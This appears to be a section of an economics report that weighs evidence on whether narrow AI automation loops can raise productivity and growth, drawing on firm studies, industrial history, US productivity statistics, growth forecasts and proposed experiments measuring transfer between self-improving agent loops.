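Many companies report how much of their code AI writes, but this measures use and is a poor guide to gains. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in over 30 million commits. They estimate that AI writes 29 percent of Python functions in the United States, and that this raised developers' quarterly output of code by 3.6 percent. Demirer and colleagues found a much larger gain, partly because their study followed people who adopted particular tools. In both studies, the share or quantity of AI-written code rose far more than downstream output.

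Anthropic is an extreme case. In June 2026, the company reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. But Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its research pace. Both can be true because writing code is only part of research. Suppose it takes 30 percent of the work, and AI does four fifths of that without taking any staff time. This would free 24 percent of staff time and speed up research by at most 32 percent. To double the pace, AI would have to free half of all working time, which includes time spent choosing experiments and waiting for results.

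The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey is harder to reconcile with this. Perhaps the engineers were thinking of the tasks they give to Claude, not their whole job. Or they may be producing much more, including experiments and tools nobody would have bothered with before, without reaching the next result much sooner.

### What firms report about profits

A survey of profits covers the whole firm, which avoids the problem of choosing the right stage. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share of respondents who reported any effect of AI on their firm's operating profit stayed at 37 percent.

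This is weak evidence, because it relies on what respondents believe about their own firms, and McKinsey sells advice on using AI. The two figures also describe different groups, since the first covers only large firms, and the second wouldn't change if firms with a tiny gain went on to make a large one. The evidence does suggest that the extra agents hadn't yet brought profits to many firms that previously had none.

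Profit is also an imperfect measure of output, because an industry's profits can stay flat while its productivity rises. If every retailer cuts the cost of handling complaints and competition forces them all to lower their prices, customers benefit but profits stay the same, though a firm that automated early should see higher profits for a while. Conversely, a pricing loop that wins customers from a rival can raise a firm's profits without making the industry more productive.

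### Changing the work around the loops

The common reply to such results is that firms have so far added AI to old ways of working, and that the large gains will come after they reorganise. Economists make a similar argument about factories and electric motors. Research on the computers that firms bought between the 1970s and the 1990s also found that they raised productivity only where firms changed their workflows, taught new skills and let more people make decisions.

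The chain model gives this reply some support. If writing code took no work and nothing else changed, releases would rise by 9.5 percent. If writing code took as much work as before but people became 20 percent more productive at each of the five later stages, releases would rise by 14 percent. Both changes together would raise releases by 31 percent. A firm that has automated coding should therefore seek modest improvements in review, integration and publishing before it tries to write code faster.

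This also makes portfolios of loops more attractive than single loops. Gains that are nearly worthless alone can become valuable once later stages improve, even though the loops share no know-how. If every stage became twice as productive, output would double.

Of the firms here, the company with the pull-request target came closest to redesigning a whole workflow. It rebuilt review around AI systems and began to approve some changes automatically, and its managers returned to writing code. Developers' estimated gains also grew with time, from 1.51 times after three months of use to 1.55 after six and 1.99 after nine, so a three-month study would have missed much of the effect.

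But AI models improved during the same months, and He and colleagues couldn't separate the two causes. They tried to measure jumps in output after three model releases, but found an equally large jump in a month with no release. The effect of the new review process can't be separated from the rest either, because the process applied to everyone in the company.

The redesign also included less checking. If AI reviewers catch what people used to catch, the company has removed a weak link and the gain is real. If they don't, faults and unreadable code will appear later and cancel some of the measured gain. Revert rates over a few months can't show which has happened.

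To isolate the effect of reorganising, researchers would need to compare several firms with the same models and similar products, where only some firms had redesigned their work around the models. Even detailed records from a single company can't provide that comparison. Researchers would also have to follow the software until customers used it.

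## Economic history and national statistics

Records from a few firms cover only a few years, which is too short to show whether many narrow improvements can transform an economy. The Industrial Revolution did transform one, and its machines were as narrow as any automation loop. A spinning jenny could only spin thread, and a power loom could only weave. If such machines caused the change that Karnofsky uses as a yardstick for transformative AI, AI may not need to be general to do the same.

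### A slow revolution in a few industries

The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley found that British growth rose much more slowly than in older histories, which describe a sudden take-off in the 1780s. They defended their estimates in *Output Growth and the British Industrial Revolution* (1992). Income per head grew by roughly 0.2 percent a year from 1760 to 1800 and by 0.5 percent from 1800 to 1830, a total rise of about a quarter in 70 years.

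Britain's total productivity growth was low because the industries with the fastest productivity growth were small. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey calculated in 1981 that productivity in cotton grew by 2.6 percent a year between 1780 and 1860, and gave the industry a weight of 7 percent in the economy. Under Hulten's rule, which multiplies the two figures, cotton added 0.18 percentage points a year to total productivity growth. Crafts and Harley's totals imply little progress outside textiles, iron, transport and farming.

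The historian Peter Temin objected in 1997 that Britain also exported hardware, haberdashery and many other manufactured goods. If only a few industries had become more productive, he argued, Britain should have started importing the rest. Harley and Crafts replied that a growing population needed foreign food, and that Britain had to export a wide range of goods to pay for it. If Temin is right, productivity improved across much more of the economy than the low estimates suggest.

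On either view, the early Industrial Revolution would meet none of this report's numerical thresholds, including a 20 percent rise in output per head within a decade. It was revolutionary because growth continued and sped up. According to the unsigned article *Eureka all day long* (2025), world output grew by 0.1 percent a year before 1700, 0.5 percent from 1700 to 1820, 1.9 percent by the end of the nineteenth century and 2.8 percent in the twentieth. Part of the increase came from population growth. Separate improvements to a fixed list of processes can't produce that pattern, because their gains run out.

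### What connected the inventions

The best-known inventions helped to improve one another. James Watt patented a more efficient steam engine in 1769, but he couldn't get a cylinder accurate enough to hold the steam. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a machine for boring cannon, and it solved Watt's problem. One of the first two engines that Watt's firm sold in 1776 pumped water from a coal mine, and the other blew air into a furnace at Wilkinson's ironworks. The engines were therefore helping to produce iron and the coal they burned.

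Machine tools, which cut and shape metal, connected even more industries. The historian Nathan Rosenberg described how American toolmakers in the nineteenth century solved problems for gun makers and then sold similar machines to makers of sewing machines, bicycles and cars. These trades had little in common except that they all needed precisely cut metal. Toolmakers also used machine tools to make better machine tools, which resembles the retailer's loop for improving its proposing agent.

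These links took a long time to affect the whole economy. Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.2 percent lower without steam engines. Crafts later calculated that steam added almost nothing to annual growth before 1830, and that its contribution peaked at about 0.4 percentage points between 1850 and 1870, more than 80 years after Watt's patent.

Ideas may have formed a stronger link than machines. Koschnick (2026), in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, tested the historian Joel Mokyr's theory that modern growth began when knowledge of how nature works and knowledge of how to make or do things started to make each other more productive. In 1759, for example, the engineer John Smeaton published experiments on model water wheels showing that a wheel fed from above did about twice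 as much work as one pushed from below, given the same water and fall.

Koschnick used a language model trained on historical text to analyse about 300,000 English book titles and patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Titles then often summarised the book. The model estimated how innovative each title was and how much it borrowed from the other kind of knowledge. In the early seventeenth century, titles that borrowed more were either as innovative as others in the same field and year or less so. The relationship turned positive around 1740. Borrowing from 14 unrelated fields, such as poetry and drama, showed no such pattern.

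This is the only evidence here of rate transfer in both directions across an economy, but it is indirect. Talented authors may have read widely and also had better ideas, which would produce the same correlation. Koschnick also tests only whether the two effects are positive. In the two-process model, growth accelerates only if the product of the transfer terms exceeds the product of the diminishing returns, and we can't tell from book titles whether that happened.

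The machines of the Industrial Revolution were narrow, but the people who improved them carried ideas from one field to another. Wilkinson saw that a tool for cannon would suit a steam engine, and Koschnick finds that fellows of the Royal Society and university-educated authors were more likely to bring in knowledge from other fields. This precedent supports the claim that narrow tools can transform an economy when people who can think across fields carry ideas between them, but it offers little support for the claim that automation loops can do so when nobody connects them.

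### Why factories waited for electricity

Electricity was a single technology that improved thousands of separate processes. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why its effect on productivity took so long to appear. Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not pass half until around 1920.

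In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft under the ceiling, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Owners put the machines that needed the most power near the shaft, stacked the floors to keep the shafts short, and had to keep the whole system turning even when only a few machines were in use. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done.

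The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. A factory could then spread over one floor, in a lighter building, with the machines arranged in the order of production. Workers could stop one machine without stopping the others. But a firm with a sound steam-powered building had little reason to abandon it, so much of the change came only when old factories wore out or growing industries built new ones.

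Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by about 0.3 percent a year in the 1910s and by more than 5 percent a year in the 1920s. David attributed about half of this acceleration to electrification, by comparing industries that adopted motors at different speeds. The rest may have had other causes, such as better-organised production lines.

Manufacturing was roughly a quarter of the American economy, so even 5 percent growth there added only about 1.25 percentage points a year to overall economic growth. The decade of fast growth came about 40 years after the first power stations.

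Firms can rearrange software faster than they could rebuild a factory, so loops needn't take 40 years. But a retailer that adds a loop to its complaints department without changing any later step is much like the factory owners who attached a motor to the old shaft. The software company that rebuilt its code review has gone further, although it is too early to tell how much it gained.

### Computers and a burst that faded

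Computers improved much faster than motors did. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, says a desk computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. But computing's share of income stayed small, as the growth models would predict for an input that complements others.

For years the gains from computers were hard to find in national figures. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, recalls the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco briefing, gives the averages for American business.

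| Period | Growth in output per hour | Growth in TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% a year | 2.0% a year |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% a year | 0.5% a year |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% a year | 0.7% a year |

The nine fast years raised output per hour about 17 percent above what the slower rate that followed would have produced. This is close to the lowest threshold for a transformation, a one-time rise of 20 percent. The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed about two thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s to making and using information technology.

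The economist John Fernald later found that the slowdown had begun before the 2008 financial crisis and was concentrated in industries that produced information technology or used it heavily. Growth in the whole economy slowed even though chips continued to improve quickly. We would expect this if firms had reorganised around computers once, collected the gain and then run short of similar improvements.

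In November, San Francisco Fed president Mary C. Daly showed a chart of average productivity growth over more than a century (*Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum*, 2026). The boom from electrification was large and long, the one from the internet was smaller, and AI has not yet matched either.

The longer record looks even less like an explosion. American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870, through electrification, antibiotics and computing. Conversable Economist suggests that the country may have needed all these inventions just to maintain that rate. If so, AI could be as important as electricity and still only replace earlier sources of growth as they run out. But none of the earlier technologies could write or test the next improvement by itself, so the steady 2 percent is weaker evidence about AI than the length of the record might suggest.

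### American productivity in 2026

The latest US productivity figures are good but not exceptional. Output per hour rose by 2.1 percent between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). In the latest quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019.

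Output per hour can rise without any improvement in know-how if firms give workers more equipment or are simply busier. A restaurant that fills its empty tables serves more meals with the same cooks and ovens, even though its methods haven't improved. The San Francisco Fed tries to remove the effect of busier periods by estimating how intensively firms use their workers and machines, partly from changes in hours per employee.

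In the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), last updated in August, TFP rose by 1.1 percent over the four quarters to mid-2026. More intensive use of labour and capital added about 1.5 percentage points to that figure. After adjusting for this, TFP fell by 0.4 percent.

American firms probably didn't become worse at turning inputs into output during those months. The quarterly estimates vary widely. Adjusted TFP grew at an annual rate of 2.35 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and shrank at a rate of 2.19 percent in the second quarter of 2026. BLS has also revised its output figures upward since August. The adjusted series shows no sign of an AI boom so far, but it can't rule out a small one.

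Li finds much the same over a longer period. Since the start of 2023, investment and more intensive use have contributed 1.3 of the 2.5 percentage points of annual growth in output per hour. TFP has grown only 0.2 points a year faster than it did from 2005 to 2022, which adds up to less than 1 percent over three and a quarter years.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that the economy has moved into a period of fast productivity growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the probability was 57 percent based on output per hour and 21 percent based on TFP. With data only up to 1997, the model's estimates were similarly inconclusive, although the computer boom had already begun. This is weak support for the researchers' cautious optimism, because they compare the present with an episode that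 turned into a boom, and a temporary wave of investment would look the same at this stage.

The Census Bureau's survey of businesses found that 18 percent of firms used AI in November 2025 and 22 percent in July 2026. The survey counts a shop that drafts its emails with a chatbot the same as a company with a hundred loops, so it doesn't measure coverage or the share of a firm's costs that AI affects.

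### Why the figures can't isolate AI

Automation loops cannot be the main cause of the recent improvement, because output per hour began to grow faster in 2023, about three years before Karpathy released autoresearch. Other uses of AI may have contributed, but so did several things that happened at the same time.

Spending on AI would produce real gains in output and output per hour even if every automation loop failed. A company that builds a data centre adds to output during construction, whether or not the computers ever make another firm more productive. Once the centre opens, the extra capital raises output per hour, while total factor productivity (TFP) may stay the same.

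The count of hours may also be wrong. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) points out that many firms include unauthorised immigrants in the headcounts they report to BLS but leave them out of state insurance records, which BLS uses to correct its employment figures. If the corrected figures omit people who are still working, output per hour looks higher than it is.

Comparing industries might help separate the effect of AI from that of booms and recessions, which affect them all. Li notes that AI use is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. Professional services contributed more to growth in 2024 and 2025 than before the pandemic, but the other three didn't. This counts against a large effect from AI so far. However, statisticians have trouble measuring the output of a school or a consultancy, and some of the benefit may go to customers in other industries.

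Measured productivity can fall even when a technology is working. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. Suppose the retailer takes two of its 100 employees off their usual jobs for a year to write metrics and reorganise records for its loops. Sales per worker drop by about 2 percent, and the national accounts mostly don't count the new procedures as investment. When the loops start to save money, measured productivity rises by more than the true improvement in that year. Messer expects the upturn within five to eight years, but he founded an AI company and has a commercial interest in that forecast. It is also easy to use the J-curve to explain any disappointing data.

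A real effect could easily go unnoticed in national statistics. If loops made processes worth 2 percent of national costs 25 percent cheaper within six months, and all of the saving reached national output, output would rise by 0.5 percent, or one percentage point of annualised growth for two quarters. In the San Francisco Fed's data, growth in output per hour varied between 0.1 and 4.6 percent within a single year. Revisions make such an effect even harder to detect. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put second-quarter growth at 1.4 percent, and the bureau later changed it to 2.1 percent.

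### Forecasts side by side

The data show so little that forecasters have to rely on assumptions. The lowest estimate here is Acemoglu's, which MIT Sloan reports as a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* gives part of his reasoning, which is that AI makes little progress in work where success is hard to check, such as hiring or teaching, and that the workers it displaces elsewhere move into such jobs.

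Oxford Economics, a consultancy, expects generative AI to make the American economy about 3.5 percent more productive over a decade. It thinks many firms still have to redesign their work before savings from AI show up in their output. It reports that published estimates of the long-run gain range from about 1 percent to more than 12 percent.

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that AI's capabilities are already exploding, but consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline. They advise readers to think first about how rich the economy will be. To double in 15 years, an economy must grow by 4.7 percent a year; to become ten times as rich over the same period, it must grow by 16.6 percent a year.

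Standard growth theory allows double-digit growth, and Moll and Imas show that a textbook model can produce it. They object that five assumptions would all have to hold in practice:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
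5. AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

The first two correspond to coverage and the elasticity of substitution, and they probably matter most. The fifth may be unnecessary for a single decade. In the earlier calculation with strict complements, loops could reach 10 percent growth for ten years without speeding up research if they made about 59 percent of the economy ten times cheaper. That condition is very demanding, and sustaining the growth after those gains ran out would require faster research.

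Moll and Imas have also bet that American output per head will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. They could win the bet even if their argument is wrong, since growth of 12 percent would still be below the threshold.

Anthropic has published its own economic scenarios. Moll and Imas note that growth stays in single digits in the "modest" and "substantial" scenarios and goes higher only in the "extreme" one. In the substantial scenario, GDP rises by 8 percent by 2030. In the extreme one, growth reaches 15 percent a year, workers receive 45 percent of all income instead of 60, and almost a fifth of people in cognitive jobs are out of work. Anthropic uses the scenarios to compare possibilities and doesn't present the extreme one as its forecast.

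Several people in the industry expect such growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the coming decade could see 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas interpret this as growth of 100 percent a year, but the doublings could be less frequent. Three in a decade would mean 23 percent a year.

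Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* gives a detailed argument for growth of perhaps ten times today's rate or more. It starts from an estimate that private research added only 0.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 1988 and 2022. Including public research raises the figure to about 0.4 points, or a fifth of the growth in output per hour. Additional equipment accounted for around half of that growth. Practice, better management and the spread of know-how explain much of the rest.

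Epoch AI therefore expects most of the gain to come from automating ordinary work. In its account, a 1 percent increase in labour raises output by about 0.6 percent. If AI can supply that labour, the economy can reinvest the extra output in more machines and more AI, so worker shortages no longer slow it down. Higher output also brings more learning from practice, and growth accelerates.

This partly supports the case for narrow loops, which mostly improve ordinary work and learn from practice. But Epoch AI's conclusion depends on AI that can replace people in nearly all jobs, including physical ones. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the figures may understate the value of research, because firms other than the one that paid for it often benefit.

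The table converts the forecasts into total output after ten years. It adds ordinary growth of 2 percent a year to the first two forecasts and assumes that the other rates apply from the first year.

| Forecast | Size | Output after ten years | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.7% gain over ten years | 1.23 times | AI can profitably do few tasks |
| Oxford Economics | 3.5% gain over ten years | 1.26 times | Firms must first redesign their work |
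| Moll and Imas | 4–5% a year | 1.5 to 1.6 times | Automation meets bottlenecks outside AI |
| Amodei | 10–15% a year | 2.6 to 4.0 times | AI greatly speeds up research |
| Epoch AI | ten times today's rate, or about 20% a year | 6.2 times | Machines replace labour and output pays for more machines |
| Aschenbrenner | 30% a year | 13.8 times | Superintelligent AI transforms research and industry |

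Moll and Imas's baseline looks cautious beside the last three rows, but would be hard to reach with separate loops. After a decade of 4.5 percent annual growth, output would be about 27 percent higher than after a decade of ordinary 2 percent growth. If tasks are strict complements and every saving reaches national output, loops could produce that gain by cutting costs by 90 percent in a quarter of the economy. If they cut the cost of each process by only 25 percent, as in the retailer's complaints department, they would have to cover 86 percent of the economy.

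## Measurements of transfer that would change the answer

Separate loops have to cover so much of the economy because no loop speeds up another. Most transfer experiments moved a finished improvement from one process to just one other, so they can't show whether loops in a large portfolio would speed each other up. In a portfolio of a hundred loops, each process might get a little help from each of the other 99, and the total could be large even if the effect between any two were too small to measure.

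### Many weak links

The two-process condition extends to n identical processes. (This derivation is illustrative and doesn't come from a published paper.) As before, A is a process's productivity, β its diminishing returns and φ the rate transfer it gets from one other process. Each process gets help from n − 1 others, so

growth rate of A = c × A^((n − 1)φ − β)

If (n − 1)φ is greater than β, growth keeps speeding up and productivity becomes infinite at a finite date. The table shows the threshold value of φ when β is 1.

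| Processes | φ at the threshold | Speed-up of one process when one other doubles its productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 19% |
| 20 | 0.053 | 3.7% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.7% |

Researchers who studied processes in pairs would almost certainly miss a φ of 0.01, because doubling one process's productivity would make the other improve only 0.7 percent faster. If the speed of improvement typically varies by 20 percent between identical runs, they would need nearly 13,000 runs with the help and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. The hyperagents experiment had five runs per condition. But if all 99 other processes doubled their productivity, the last one would improve twice as fast, and a handful of runs would be enough to detect that. It therefore makes sense to expose a new process to a whole portfolio's experience at once.

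Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a more general condition for research organisations that learn from one another. He divides the help each organisation gets from every other by the rate at which its own research gets harder. From these ratios he calculates the network's spectral radius, which is roughly the factor by which a small improvement grows each time it passes through the network. If the spectral radius is above 1, improvements grow even if every organisation would fall short alone. For n identical processes it equals (n − 1)φ/β, so the two conditions agree in that case.

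Real portfolios would have fewer links, because an agent with 200 trials can't test ideas from 99 other loops. If each process gets useful help from only four others, the required φ stays at 0.25 however large the portfolio is. As with two processes, help also has to flow back, so the links must form closed circuits.

A few links may matter much more than the rest. Suppose the retailer's loop for improving its proposing agent helps 99 business loops with a φ of 0.5. The portfolio then explodes if each business loop helps the proposer with a φ of just over 0.02. In a growth model of linked industries, the economist Huang finds that a link's importance depends on both industries' positions in the network, as well as on how much knowledge flows between them. A random sample of pairs could easily miss the most important links.

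Even above the threshold, tasks without loops cap total output, and delays limit how fast output can grow. If an improvement takes a year to return through the network and comes back 1.2 times as large, its effect can't grow by more than 20 percent a year, however many trials the loops run.

### Following one loop's experience into another

A basic test of rate transfer could use the retailer's complaints and returns departments:

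1. Run the complaints loop for 200 trials with a fixed language model. Save the improved agent and a full record of what the loop tried, why, and with what result.
2. Start loops on returns in four groups of at least 20 runs, with the same model and 200 trials each. One group starts from nothing, another gets the improved complaints agent, and another gets both the agent and the record. The remaining group gets the agent and an equally long record from an unrelated loop.
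3. Score the returns agents on held-out cases every 20 trials.
4. Count the trials each group needs to get from one fixed score to a higher one, such as from 75 to 80 percent.
5. Repeat with complaints runs of 50 and 800 trials, and then in the opposite direction, from returns to complaints.

Level transfer would show up as a higher starting score, and rate transfer as fewer trials needed to improve between the same two scores. If the complaints agent's productivity doubled and the returns loop then needed 75 trials instead of 100, φ would be about 0.42. Comparing the runs of different lengths shows whether the help keeps growing. A loop that had only learned to keep good notes might help another loop as much after 50 trials as after 800, and such help can't sustain an acceleration.

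Yu, Xia and colleagues (2026) have done much of this for coding agents in *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement*. A loop first improved a harness on one set of computing tasks, and further loops then continued improving it on a newer set. Some of them received a record of earlier edits, including the problem each edit addressed and the edit's predicted and actual effects. All of them used the same model and had ten rounds of five proposals. In ten pairs of runs, the loops with the record finished 2.36 points higher on average and were ahead in nine of the pairs.

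This is the matched test of rate transfer between related tasks that earlier experiments lacked, and its result is positive. But both sets of tasks come from the Terminal-Bench family of benchmarks, and transfer ran in only one direction. The test also compares final scores, so we can't tell whether the advantage would have lasted beyond ten rounds.

In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents sequences of three to five machine-learning tasks, with 30 minutes for each task. Each agent did every sequence twice, once keeping its session and files between tasks and once starting each task afresh. Agents that kept their session and files led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale a quarter of the way through the time limit, and by 1.2 points at the end.

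Experience mostly helped agents reach a working solution sooner. When Qin and colleagues measured both time and score from the first valid solution, experience had a negative effect for all five agents. This may not be evidence against rate transfer, because some experienced agents began with better solutions and so had less room to improve. Measuring the time between fixed scores would avoid this problem. Most of the results also come from a single pair of runs.

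Other benchmarks measure transfer in a way that can't show a change in speed. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), for example, tests improvement within a task separately from transfer to a held-out task, and reports transfer as the difference between two scores.

Companies have begun to measure transfer over time. Most of Yu's co-authors work at Google, and Qin did the research at RBC Borealis, the Royal Bank of Canada's AI research institute. But both papers use benchmarks, and no firm seems to have published such measurements for its own business processes.

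### Portfolios with and without a shared archive

To look for many weak links, researchers could assemble 130 processes and randomly set 30 aside. From the remaining 100, they would form portfolios of 5, 20 and 100 processes. They would run each portfolio once with all the loops reading from and adding to a shared archive, and once, as a control, with each loop using only its own records. Every loop would get the same number of trials and the same amount of computing, including any used to read the archive.

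The researchers then start new loops on the 30 unseen processes. Some use a shared archive, some use an equally long record from one isolated loop, and some start with nothing. The researchers again count the trials each loop takes to get from one fixed score to another. The processes have to be new because an archive could contain ready-made answers to the old ones.

If new loops keep getting faster as the archive grows from 5 processes to 100, many processes are helping them. If the speed stops rising at 20 processes, the rest add little. The result also gives an estimate of total transfer, the equivalent of (n − 1)φ. If the processes in the portfolio became 50 percent more productive on average and the archive made new loops 20 percent faster, total transfer would be about 0.45. Researchers could compare this with β, which they can estimate from how quickly each loop slows down as its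 own process improves.

*XferAgent* (2026) shows why measurements of transfer need to control for the total amount of experience. Agents that shared what they had learned from general-assistant questions were right 40.4 percent of the time in groups of two, 47.2 percent in groups of four and 55.0 percent in groups of eight. But larger groups also had more practice in total, from 40 attempts for two agents to 160 for eight. Two agents with 80 attempts each might have done as well as eight with 20 each.

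A comparison with no archive is just as important, because earlier experience can make agents perform worse. *MC-EvoBench* (2026) tested agents in Minecraft with related, unrelated, shuffled or no earlier experience. Related experience never beat no experience at completing stages of a task. On making stone tools, average completion was 5 percent with related experience and 15 percent with none. Shuffled experience beat related experience in all three tests, although with only five runs per condition some of this could be luck. Unrelated experience did even worse than related experience, so a study that compared only those two would have found a benefit.

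*Knowledge-Centric Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a useful design for the archive. Agents post claims and reply to one another with supporting or contradicting evidence, and the system keeps principles that recur across tasks. The agents stay simple and disposable, so any improvement over time must come from the archive.

### Loops introduced across a firm in random order

A retailer with 60 branches could measure how much of the gains from its automation loops reach total output. It would give every branch the same set of loops, starting with ten randomly chosen branches and adding ten more every two months. The last ten would serve as a comparison group and get no loops until the study ends.

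The outcome is a branch's output, valued at constant prices, divided by its total cost, including computing, checking and the time managers spend on the loops. For example, the cost savings in the automated processes might be enough to raise the branch's output per dollar by 1 percent. If output per dollar rises by only 0.6 percent, pass-through is 60 percent.

The same study can test transfer by giving a random half of the later branches the earlier branches' records. If transfer occurs, those branches should need fewer trials than the other half to improve from one given score to another. Comparing later branches with earlier ones wouldn't be enough, because staff may have become better at setting up loops in the meantime.

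The effect of one small loop would be too small to detect. If output per dollar varies by 5 percent between branches for other reasons, comparing 30 branches with loops to 30 without can reliably detect only a difference of at least about 3.6 percent. Measuring each branch before and after would help, but the retailer would probably still have to introduce many loops together. It should also choose branches that don't compete for the same customers, and keep the findings from managers of the branches without loops. To learn whether the whole market gains, researchers would have to randomise by town and include rival shops.

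### The same studies at greater distances

Researchers could repeat each study at increasing distances, with the same control groups each time. They would apply the complaints loop's experience to complaints in another branch, then to returns, then to warehouse routes, and finally to a hospital's appointment bookings. In the portfolio study, they would choose unseen processes from increasingly distant fields. In the firm study, departments would share their records first, followed by firms in different industries. The researchers would then estimate φ for each distance and direction.

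Strong transfer at the shortest distance would provide little evidence about explosive growth. A hundred complaints departments with the same problems are effectively one process with a hundred times as many trials. They share one supply of possible improvements, so counting them as a hundred processes would make the threshold look much easier to reach than it is.

Transfer may not fall steadily with the distance between domains. *RecurSciBench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific research tasks, found that experience from one domain sometimes helped in other domains without measurably helping in its own. One system got worse overall whatever experience it received. Another had learned to choose the simplest of several nearly equal solutions, and this habit made it discard variables that a new task needed. Researchers should therefore define the distances in advance and report results for every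 pair of domains, including those where transfer did harm.

### Holding the model fixed

When a firm installs a new general-purpose model, all its loops may start to find improvements faster. This can look like transfer, even though no loop has learned from another. Yu and colleagues show how large this effect can be by measuring success rates on held-out computing tasks with four successive Gemini models.

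| Gemini model | Success rate with the unimproved harness | Points added by a new loop | Points added by a loop with inherited experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| 3.5 Flash | 70.2% | 3.1 | 6.6 |
| 3.8 Flash | 87.2% | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 Argon | 89.7% | 5.9 | 5.1 |

(The loop in the first row of the last column had nothing to inherit, but it did keep the new kind of record.)

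The final scores of the loops in the last column rose from 22.4 to 94.8 percent, but the score of the unimproved harness rose by almost exactly as much, so the final scores alone don't show how much accumulated experience contributed. With any one model, the loops added between 1.7 and 6.6 points. Inherited experience beat a new loop on two of the three later models.

All four studies therefore need a model that doesn't change, which rules out a hosted service that its developer may update without notice. If a study has to switch models, every group should switch on the same day. The change in the control group's results then measures the new model's effect, but the new model may also be better at using an archive, so researchers should analyse the periods before and after the switch separately.

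Fast progress alone isn't evidence of transfer. Burtsev points out that more computing power or more staff can speed up research without causing improvements to amplify, and that growth in a network just above the threshold may at first look ordinary.

Holding the model fixed excludes transfer that happens through training. If a developer trains its next model on records from thousands of loops, the records from one loop can improve the model's work in others. To measure this, the developer would have to train two versions, one with the records and one without, which only a few companies could do.

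### What AI companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could feasibly share about their research. They consider three unknowns the most important: how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient inside the laboratories, how much models contribute directly to research, and how research spending is divided among people, data and computing. The table shows the items from the list that are most relevant to transfer or to the other conditions for a transformation.

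| Data | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| A randomised trial of how a more capable model affects researchers' productivity | Rate transfer from AI models to AI research |
| Gains in algorithmic efficiency at several scales | Whether findings carry over to larger models |
| Computing spent on experiments, by field and over time | Which fields could pass findings to each other |
| Use of AI on particular tasks, linked to the output of firms or industries | Coverage and pass-through |
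| Revenue over time, and how financing costs respond to better models | Reinvestment |

Other items on the list help measure feedback within AI research but not transfer between processes. These include staff numbers by seniority and role, the computing used to train models since 2024, and spending on data. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on spending for the computing that AI systems use to do research.

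Some of the ideal studies would be expensive. To learn how well computing can replace researchers, for example, a laboratory could randomly assign its teams different amounts of each. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

The list wouldn't show which findings moved from one process to another. A laboratory could track this by recording, for each change it keeps, where the idea came from and which later projects used it. The log would show how common these transfers are and whether they form closed circuits. It couldn't prove that borrowing sped anything up, because people tend to borrow the best ideas.

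### Findings that matter without transfer

Evidence about coverage could settle whether loops can meet the lowest threshold, a one-time rise of 20 percent. With strict complements and full pass-through, loops could produce that rise by making 19 percent of the economy ten times cheaper. If they made each process only 25 percent cheaper, they would have to cover 67 percent of the economy. A survey that recorded the share of each firm's costs that loops cover, and the saving on those costs, would therefore be more useful than another count of firms that use AI.

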